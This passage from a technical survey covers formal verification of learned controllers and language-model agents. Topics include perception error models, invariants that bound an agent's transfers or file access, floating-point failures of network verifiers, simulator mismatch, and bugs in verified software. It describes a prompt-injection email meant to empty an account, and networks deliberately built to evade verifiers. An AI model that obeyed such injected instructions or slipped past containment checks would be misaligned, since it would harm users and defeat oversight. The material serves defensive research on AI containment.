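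A deterministic generator draws only one image per state, so the proof leaves out the variation that makes camera input difficult to handle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) raises this objection and keeps the latent variables. It resolved over 80% of the state space on a benchmark with colour images. The 2024 work on surrogate verification reduces the accumulated error differently. It adds the plant's equations to the network as an extra layer, so that a verifier can bound several steps together. One of its two test cases is an emergency braking system.

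### Using measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, then counted how TaxiNet classified 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images taken while the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right.

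At each decision, the model draws a reading at random according to these rates, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves to a new zone. The program PRISM then computes the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. With the published rates, the controller wrongly turns right about 27% of the time, mostly because TaxiNet reads the heading as left. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right, and another right turn would take it past the limit. The chance that the controller turns right again from here is about 3.7%, so the probability of turning too far within two decisions is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

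The team also added a check on the network's internal values, which rejects an image if those values match a pattern linked to past errors. The system then takes another picture, and aborts after too many rejections. About 82% of images passed the check, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy on those images was 76% instead of 70%. The calculated risk also fell.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the 11,108 images are representative and that the mix of images doesn't change over time. Their model also treats errors at successive decisions as independent, although a shadow that misleads the network in one image is likely to appear in the next. If the network errs 10% of the time and three errors in a row cause an accident, the risk over three decisions is 0.1% when errors are independent but could be as high as 10% when they persist.

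Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dropped the assumption of a fixed mix. They split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts exactly on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%.

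| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones.

To cover any sequence of conditions, Watson and colleagues use an invariant on probabilities instead of states. In their small example, a system has two working states, with a 20% chance of failing during a period from one and 10% from the other. The condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. If it holds at the start of a period, it also holds at the end among the runs that haven't failed. The chance of failing in one period is then at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 17%. (They print 15%, which is too low for a system that starts at 0.7 and 0.3.)

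If the same condition and the same limit ε work for every kind of period, the chance of failing within k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever order the periods come in. With ε = 17%, this bound reaches 84% after ten periods, so the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs.

Measured rates are uncertain, so *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each rate with a confidence interval and proves that the resulting model of the whole system is conservative. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a statistical test of whether a new environment matches the model. The test could distinguish familiar environments from shifted ones.

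### Assuming nothing about a language model

For a program that calls a language model, we can often use the assumption that failed for the camera, which is that the learned component can produce any output. This is called *havoc* in verification languages. The proof then concerns only the surrounding code, which decides what to do with the output.

Suppose an assistant can request transfers from a bank account, and the total must never exceed 500. The program keeps the total so far in a variable s, which starts at 0. When the model requests an amount a, the code executes the transfer and adds a to s only if a ≥ 0 and s + a ≤ 500. Otherwise it does nothing. The invariant is s ≤ 500:

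1. Start: 0 ≤ 500.
2. Step: if the code executes the transfer, the new total is s + a, which the test has just shown to be at most 500. If it refuses, s stays the same.
3. Safety: the invariant is the property itself.

The step condition holds for every a, so the proof does not depend on the model's weights. It still holds if the model is retrained, replaced with another model, or given an email with hidden instructions to empty the account.

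This proof doesn't need the test a ≥ 0, since s + a ≤ 500 is enough. But without that test, s may not equal the money sent. For example, the model could request a transfer of −1,000. If the bank ignores this but the program still lowers s to −1,000, the model can then send 1,500 while s never exceeds 500. To prove the property we care about, that the money sent is at most 500, we also need the invariant that s equals the money sent.

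The approach works here because the program keeps the total itself. A shield for a physical controller needs a trustworthy measurement of the state. If a learned camera system provides that measurement, the shield needs one of the assumptions above.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an assistant that handles emails and payments to show which rules code can enforce. Code can enforce a daily cap per recipient, or a rule to send nothing after the user withdraws access. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved addresses depends on a judgement about text, which only a fallible classifier can make. Making the classifier stricter reduces leaks but blocks more harmless emails. Code that decides before each action also can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes.

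We also can't tell from a and s whether the user wanted a transfer. A malicious email could make the assistant send 500 to a thief, and the invariant would still hold. We can get closer by recording the transfers that the user has approved and requiring every executed transfer to be on that list. This proves that the user approved each transfer, provided the approval doesn't pass through the model and the user sees the real amount and recipient. If the model writes the description that the user sees, the user may approve the wrong transfer.

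### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents out of language-model calls. They modelled the language model in Dafny as a method with no body, so the verifier has to allow for any action of the permitted types. There are four kinds of action. The proof establishes three invariants over the record of a run:

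- Every file the agent has read is inside its workspace folder.
- Every tool it has called is on an approved list.
- The number of steps has not exceeded a fixed limit.

The proof uses an abstract description of the system, which states the policy, and a concrete one, which follows the framework's loop. Dafny checks that each concrete step matches an abstract step for the same action, and that the abstract steps obey the policy. A rejected action counts as a step that has no effect. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, which the agent runs.

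Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. To keep the specifications from merely restating the code, Moon and Varshney had the models write the safety property without seeing the code. Their software also weakened the invariant and inserted errors into the proof, and accepted a specification only if these altered versions failed. They ran the procedure four times on two example agents, with and without access to the code. Dafny proved everything, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent.

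One of the successful proofs was nearly worthless because the property it proved did not restrict the agent. This was the second agent, which looks up documents to answer questions, and its data did not match the fields in the template for the safety property. When the model could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the corresponding field empty. The property required every entry in a list to be permitted, which is true of an empty list, so the proof succeeded, and none of the checks caught the problem. Without access to the code, the model reused the template's fields for the agent's data, and the property did restrict the agent.

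The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the second invariant still holds, but the agent can do whatever those commands can do. The guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world goes through the verified loop.

### Larger agent systems and the question of truth

Agents now create other agents and write their own tools, so the invariants have to cover more than one loop. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) built a system for this at Amazon in Lean, so their theorems apply to the checks in the code that runs. They proved that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it. They also proved that an agent and all its descendants can spend no more than the first agent's budget, but this proof covers only one batch of loans from parents to children. Later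 loans and repayments need a further invariant.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes whole programs, and each one is type-checked before it runs. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from the database DBLP. Only the function that fetches from DBLP can create values of the entry type, and the function that writes to the file accepts nothing else. A program that makes up an entry fails the type check, and the model has to try again. The agent can sort and filter entries freely. The type check rules out invented references, but the agent may still pick papers that have nothing to do with the request.

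Some systems translate text into logic to try to bring its meaning into the proof. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction over an agent's run that the agent never reaches an unauthorised state, assuming its requests are translated correctly. Checking that assumption is as hard as working out what the text means in the first place.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to proving that an answer is true. A language model proposes a claim and a derivation, and Lean accepts the claim only if it follows from recorded tool results and a fixed set of human-reviewed premises. But if a table in the source contains a wrong number, the system can derive a false answer from it and mark that answer as verified.

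## What does the proof leave out about the deployed system?

An invariant proof is a theorem about the formulas Init, Next and Safe, so it applies to a real car or aircraft only as far as those formulas describe the machine. The previous section covered one possible mismatch, between the true state and a learned component's estimate of it from a camera image. The guarantee can also fail because of the hardware's arithmetic, the physics, the specification, the unverified code around the proved part, or the tools that accepted the proof.

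### Arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but processors round after almost every operation. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of the exact answer, 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct result. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, and hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may not always use the same order.

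Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a robustness proof false. They trained image classifiers on two datasets and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to determine exactly whether any small change to an image alters its label. They then ran the networks with five different PyTorch implementations. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a slightly changed image that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled out any such image. Every implementation failed at least eight times, and one that trades some accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

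Jia and Rinard looked for images that the verifier only just accepted, so a quarter is not the failure rate for ordinary images. They warn that verifying the network against slightly larger changes than necessary does not guarantee a fix, because nobody has proved how much larger would be enough.

Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the bounds always contain the network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network's output can still fall outside these bounds if the verifier does not know the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

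Szász and colleagues tested this with digit classifiers that they had built to behave differently on different computers. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on a graphics processor when the software handled ten images at a time instead of one. They ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations. None detected the problem in the network that depended on precision or in the hardest of the networks that depended on the order of addition. That last network never misbehaved on any of the eight set-ups they tried, so the failure that the verifiers missed there was possible but had not been observed.

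An ordinary trained network is unlikely to change this drastically by accident. The result matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust and relies on a verifier to approve it. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to require strong assumptions about the computer. For example, if the computer always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can reproduce that order, precision and rounding exactly.

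### A game against bounded errors

In a closed loop, rounding errors matter if they can push the system out of its invariant. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE, a method for proving that a network chooses only actions that a control envelope allows, to cover such errors. The extension also covers sensor and motor errors, provided each error has a known limit.

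Their example is a robot at distance p from a wall. It chooses a speed v towards the wall at least once per second, and it must keep p ≥ 0. With exact numbers, the rule 0 ≤ v ≤ p is safe. But at p = 0 the rule allows only v = 0, and any error towards the wall causes a collision. The rule has to allow negative speeds, because a robot that can never back away may drift to the wall through many small errors, even if it slows down earlier.

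Teuber and colleagues describe the general problem as a game. In each control cycle, the controller chooses an action that the envelope allows. An opponent chooses the errors, within their limits, and everything the environment does. The envelope is robust if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe forever. A network is safe if its choices amount to such a strategy, and a network verifier can check this by treating the errors as additional inputs. Testing the envelope first is worthwhile because, if it is not robust, no retraining will produce a network that passes.

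A short calculation shows how a margin absorbs the errors. Let the robot's controller be

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, this gives v = 0 at the wall and satisfies the exact rule everywhere. But if the motor runs 0.25 too fast towards the wall at p = 0, the robot is at −0.25 one second later. With M = 9.5, the controller makes the robot back away at 0.5 when p = 0. Suppose the sensor also reads 0.25 too high and the motor again runs 0.25 too fast towards the wall. At p = 0, the reading is 0.25 and the controller commands 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. The motor delivers about −0.006, so the robot is just clear of the wall one second later. This is the worst case, because there is more room at larger distances. The margin of 0.5 covers both errors, but without errors the robot comes to rest about 0.53 from the wall instead of moving ever closer to it.

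Once the proof tolerates an error of 0.25, the hardware can use faster arithmetic with fewer bits. Fixed-point numbers are stored as integers, with a set number of binary digits after the point, so a tool can prove a limit on the total rounding error. For the robot, the computation with 32-bit numbers had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 machine cycles. The tool Daisy found a version that stays within 0.25, uses at most 17 bits per number and takes 30 cycles.

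The cruise-control envelope that VerSAILLE had used failed the robustness test because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. The invariant for the car in earlier sections has the same weakness. At 10 m/s with B = 6 m/s², a gap of 8.34 m just satisfies the invariant. If the brakes deliver only 5.9 m/s², the car needs 8.47 m to stop and hits the car ahead at about 1.3 m/s. Using 5.9 in the invariant instead of 6 would fix this and require a gap only 14 cm longer. Teuber and colleagues revised their envelope to allow for inexact braking, proved it safe and robust, and then checked the network again.

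| Network | Proof with exact arithmetic | Proof with errors | Bits per number, one format throughout | Bits saved by mixing formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 3.7% |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.1% |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" in force | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 6.2% |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" in force | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 5.2% |

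The aircraft networks are the two that VerSAILLE had already proved safe with exact arithmetic. The first cruise-control network's acceleration may be off by up to 1.0, about 1% of full braking in the original model. The second network's outputs may be off by only 0.01. It chooses the highest-scoring of three actions, so a tiny error can change the action when two scores are nearly equal, but the proof shows that such changes are harmless.

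Generating the fixed-point code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network. Mixing formats saved few bits and hardly any running time, so the benefit for these networks is mainly the guarantee. That guarantee depends on the limits on the errors being correct. Daisy proves the limit for rounding errors, but someone has to measure how wrong a sensor or a brake can be.

### The physical model

The game still models the system with a set of differential equations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how easily two descriptions of the same system can differ. It uses a public case study of a highway car with a neural network controller, which came with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

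Their model contains the controlled car and one other car in the same lane, ahead or behind. Unlike in the earlier car example, the other car can change its acceleration at any moment. The controlled car decides at least every T seconds, at irregular intervals, and its brakes may deliver anything from a guaranteed rate b to a maximum rate B. When it is behind, the invariant requires that the cars are not touching now, and that they would not touch after both had braked to a stop, even if the controlled car managed only b and the other car braked at B:

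x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B).

Here x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, y and w are those of the other car, and L is the length of a car. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, with the controlled car braking at b = 5 m/s² and the other at B = 8 m/s². They need 90 m and 56.25 m to stop, so the gap between the bumpers must be more than 33.75 m. KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, however long the trip and whatever the values of the constants. A second proof extended the result to a controller that brakes, coasts or accelerates depending on which of three network outputs is highest.

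These proofs did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study. In the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator used to train those networks, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is doing 10 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, "brake" changes the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The simulator also always provided full braking power, although the specification allows weaker braking, and it sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

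Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct. They switched the simulator to a setting where the network controls acceleration directly, and trained a new network. The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of the input space where the network breaks the envelope's rules. They started a simulation from one state in each region. With the simulator's usual drivers, 538 runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented all of these crashes. When the car in front made an emergency stop, 3,593 runs ended in a crash.

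The network had little chance to learn emergency stops, because the simulated drivers follow a model developed to study traffic jams and rarely brake hard. In 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked hard and the network had only the weaker brakes, it crashed 996 times, although every run started inside the invariant. A run-time monitor or a shield derived from the proof reduced this to zero. The shield is meant to act only while the observed motion fits the proof's model, but the simulator's motion failed to fit so often that the shield would have been off in most states. The researchers relaxed the test to check little more than whether the state was inside the invariant. The theorem doesn't cover motion that breaks its equations, so the absence of crashes is partly an experimental result.

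The researchers trained a second network differently. Most training runs started inside the invariant, each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control cycle, and the brakes always delivered 5 m/s². They also cut the network to two layers of 16 units to make it easier to verify. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard-braking cars. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, all of which the random test runs had missed. Runs started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes with the usual drivers and 8,713 with an emergency stop.

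Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the theorem, because the cars collided even when the controlled car braked fully. This happened in 181 runs with the usual drivers and 40 with an emergency stop. The cause was that the simulator moves the cars in small time steps. For example, a car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 10 m, but a simulation that holds the speed fixed for each tenth of a second gives 10.5 m, and one with steps of a hundredth gives 10.05 m. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network's actions remained.

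Prebet and colleagues consider the simulator, as supplied, an unreliable basis for training a safe car controller. They add that the model can also be wrong, and that a written specification to settle which one is wrong may not always exist. The study did not use a real car. The proof covers a single lane and exact measurements, and it is unclear how well it describes a highway.

### Bugs in verified software

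A verified program also depends on code that has no proof, such as the part that reads data from the network. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
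|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got half of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified if a signal interrupted it |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice if the network duplicated a message |

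Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. The connecting code and the specifications are usually only a few hundred lines long, so it is practical to test them heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but later cases follow a similar pattern. The bug in the Lean runtime that kirancodes.me reported is an overflow, like the one in the two-integer program on a 32-bit machine. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24. A 156-byte file can specify a size so close to 2⁶⁴ that the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read all n bytes into a 23-byte space.

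The pattern has exceptions. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library he helps to develop. By June, Kobeissi had listed four bugs in its specifications and proofs, besides the nine in parts without proofs. One was a wrong constant for decompressing data, and another was a wrong specification of multiplication, which made further proofs unsound. Bhargavan also reports that the developers of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, twice found errors in the specifications they were proving the code against.

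Wrong specifications are also common in benchmarks for AI systems that write proofs. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 software projects to verify, audited its own specifications by trying to prove them false for the reference program or impossible to satisfy. The audit found 38 defects in 9 of the projects.

### Errors in the verifiers

A bug in the SMT solver can make a false invariant appear proven. The step condition passes its check when the solver reports that a formula has no solution. Unlike a reported solution, which includes values that anyone can check, this result comes with no values to check.

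Such bugs exist. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. One of the solvers is Z3, which Dafny uses and which checked the environment half in the bridge-predicate experiments. His remedy is to make the solver write down a proof that a much smaller program can check. Suppose a formula requires "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The proof has two steps:

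1. x must be true. If it were false, the first requirement would force y to be true and the second would force it to be false.
2. The formula has no solution. With x true, the third requirement forces y to be true and the fourth forces it to be false.

The solver may have searched for a long time to find these steps, but the checker only has to follow them. In Philipp's system, AI agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct, and a person reviewed the specifications. These checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 software packages. People still have to trust the proof assistant's kernel and the programs that read the input files, among other things.

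Network verifiers have had the same trouble. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every property in one benchmark, but some of those results were unsound because of the way it used an external solver. The error was hard to notice because nobody knew the right answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, for which they trained 26 networks with 206 known violations that ordinary searches for counterexamples miss. Any verifier that claims to have proved one of the violated properties must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN. Song and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to check their forward-invariant sets. *SoundnessBench* joined the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Passing it does not show that a verifier has no bugs.

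*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the format for stating properties to neural network verifiers, also helps by defining the task more clearly. Its developers formalized the meaning of queries in the proof assistant Agda. The formalization includes a definition over the real numbers, which settles what a query means but does not describe how a processor rounds.

Some network verifiers can now produce proofs that a separate program can check. For the small network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), such a proof could list the split at 0 and the bound on each half. Real proofs contain many such cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that these proofs take up a lot of memory, and that the verifier has to turn off some shortcuts it cannot justify in the proof. The paper makes one shortcut usable by splitting the proof in two. One part shows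 that a simplified network has the property, and the other shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove steps that the final argument does not need. On average, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. As Zhou and colleagues point out, proof production is still specific to particular verifiers, so it can't be used to check other verifiers' results.

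Checking a proof rules out mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but the proof still applies only to the verifier's model of the network. The digit classifier that failed in 32-bit arithmetic behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so a correct proof of its robustness in exact arithmetic could pass every check even though the 32-bit version gets almost every digit wrong.
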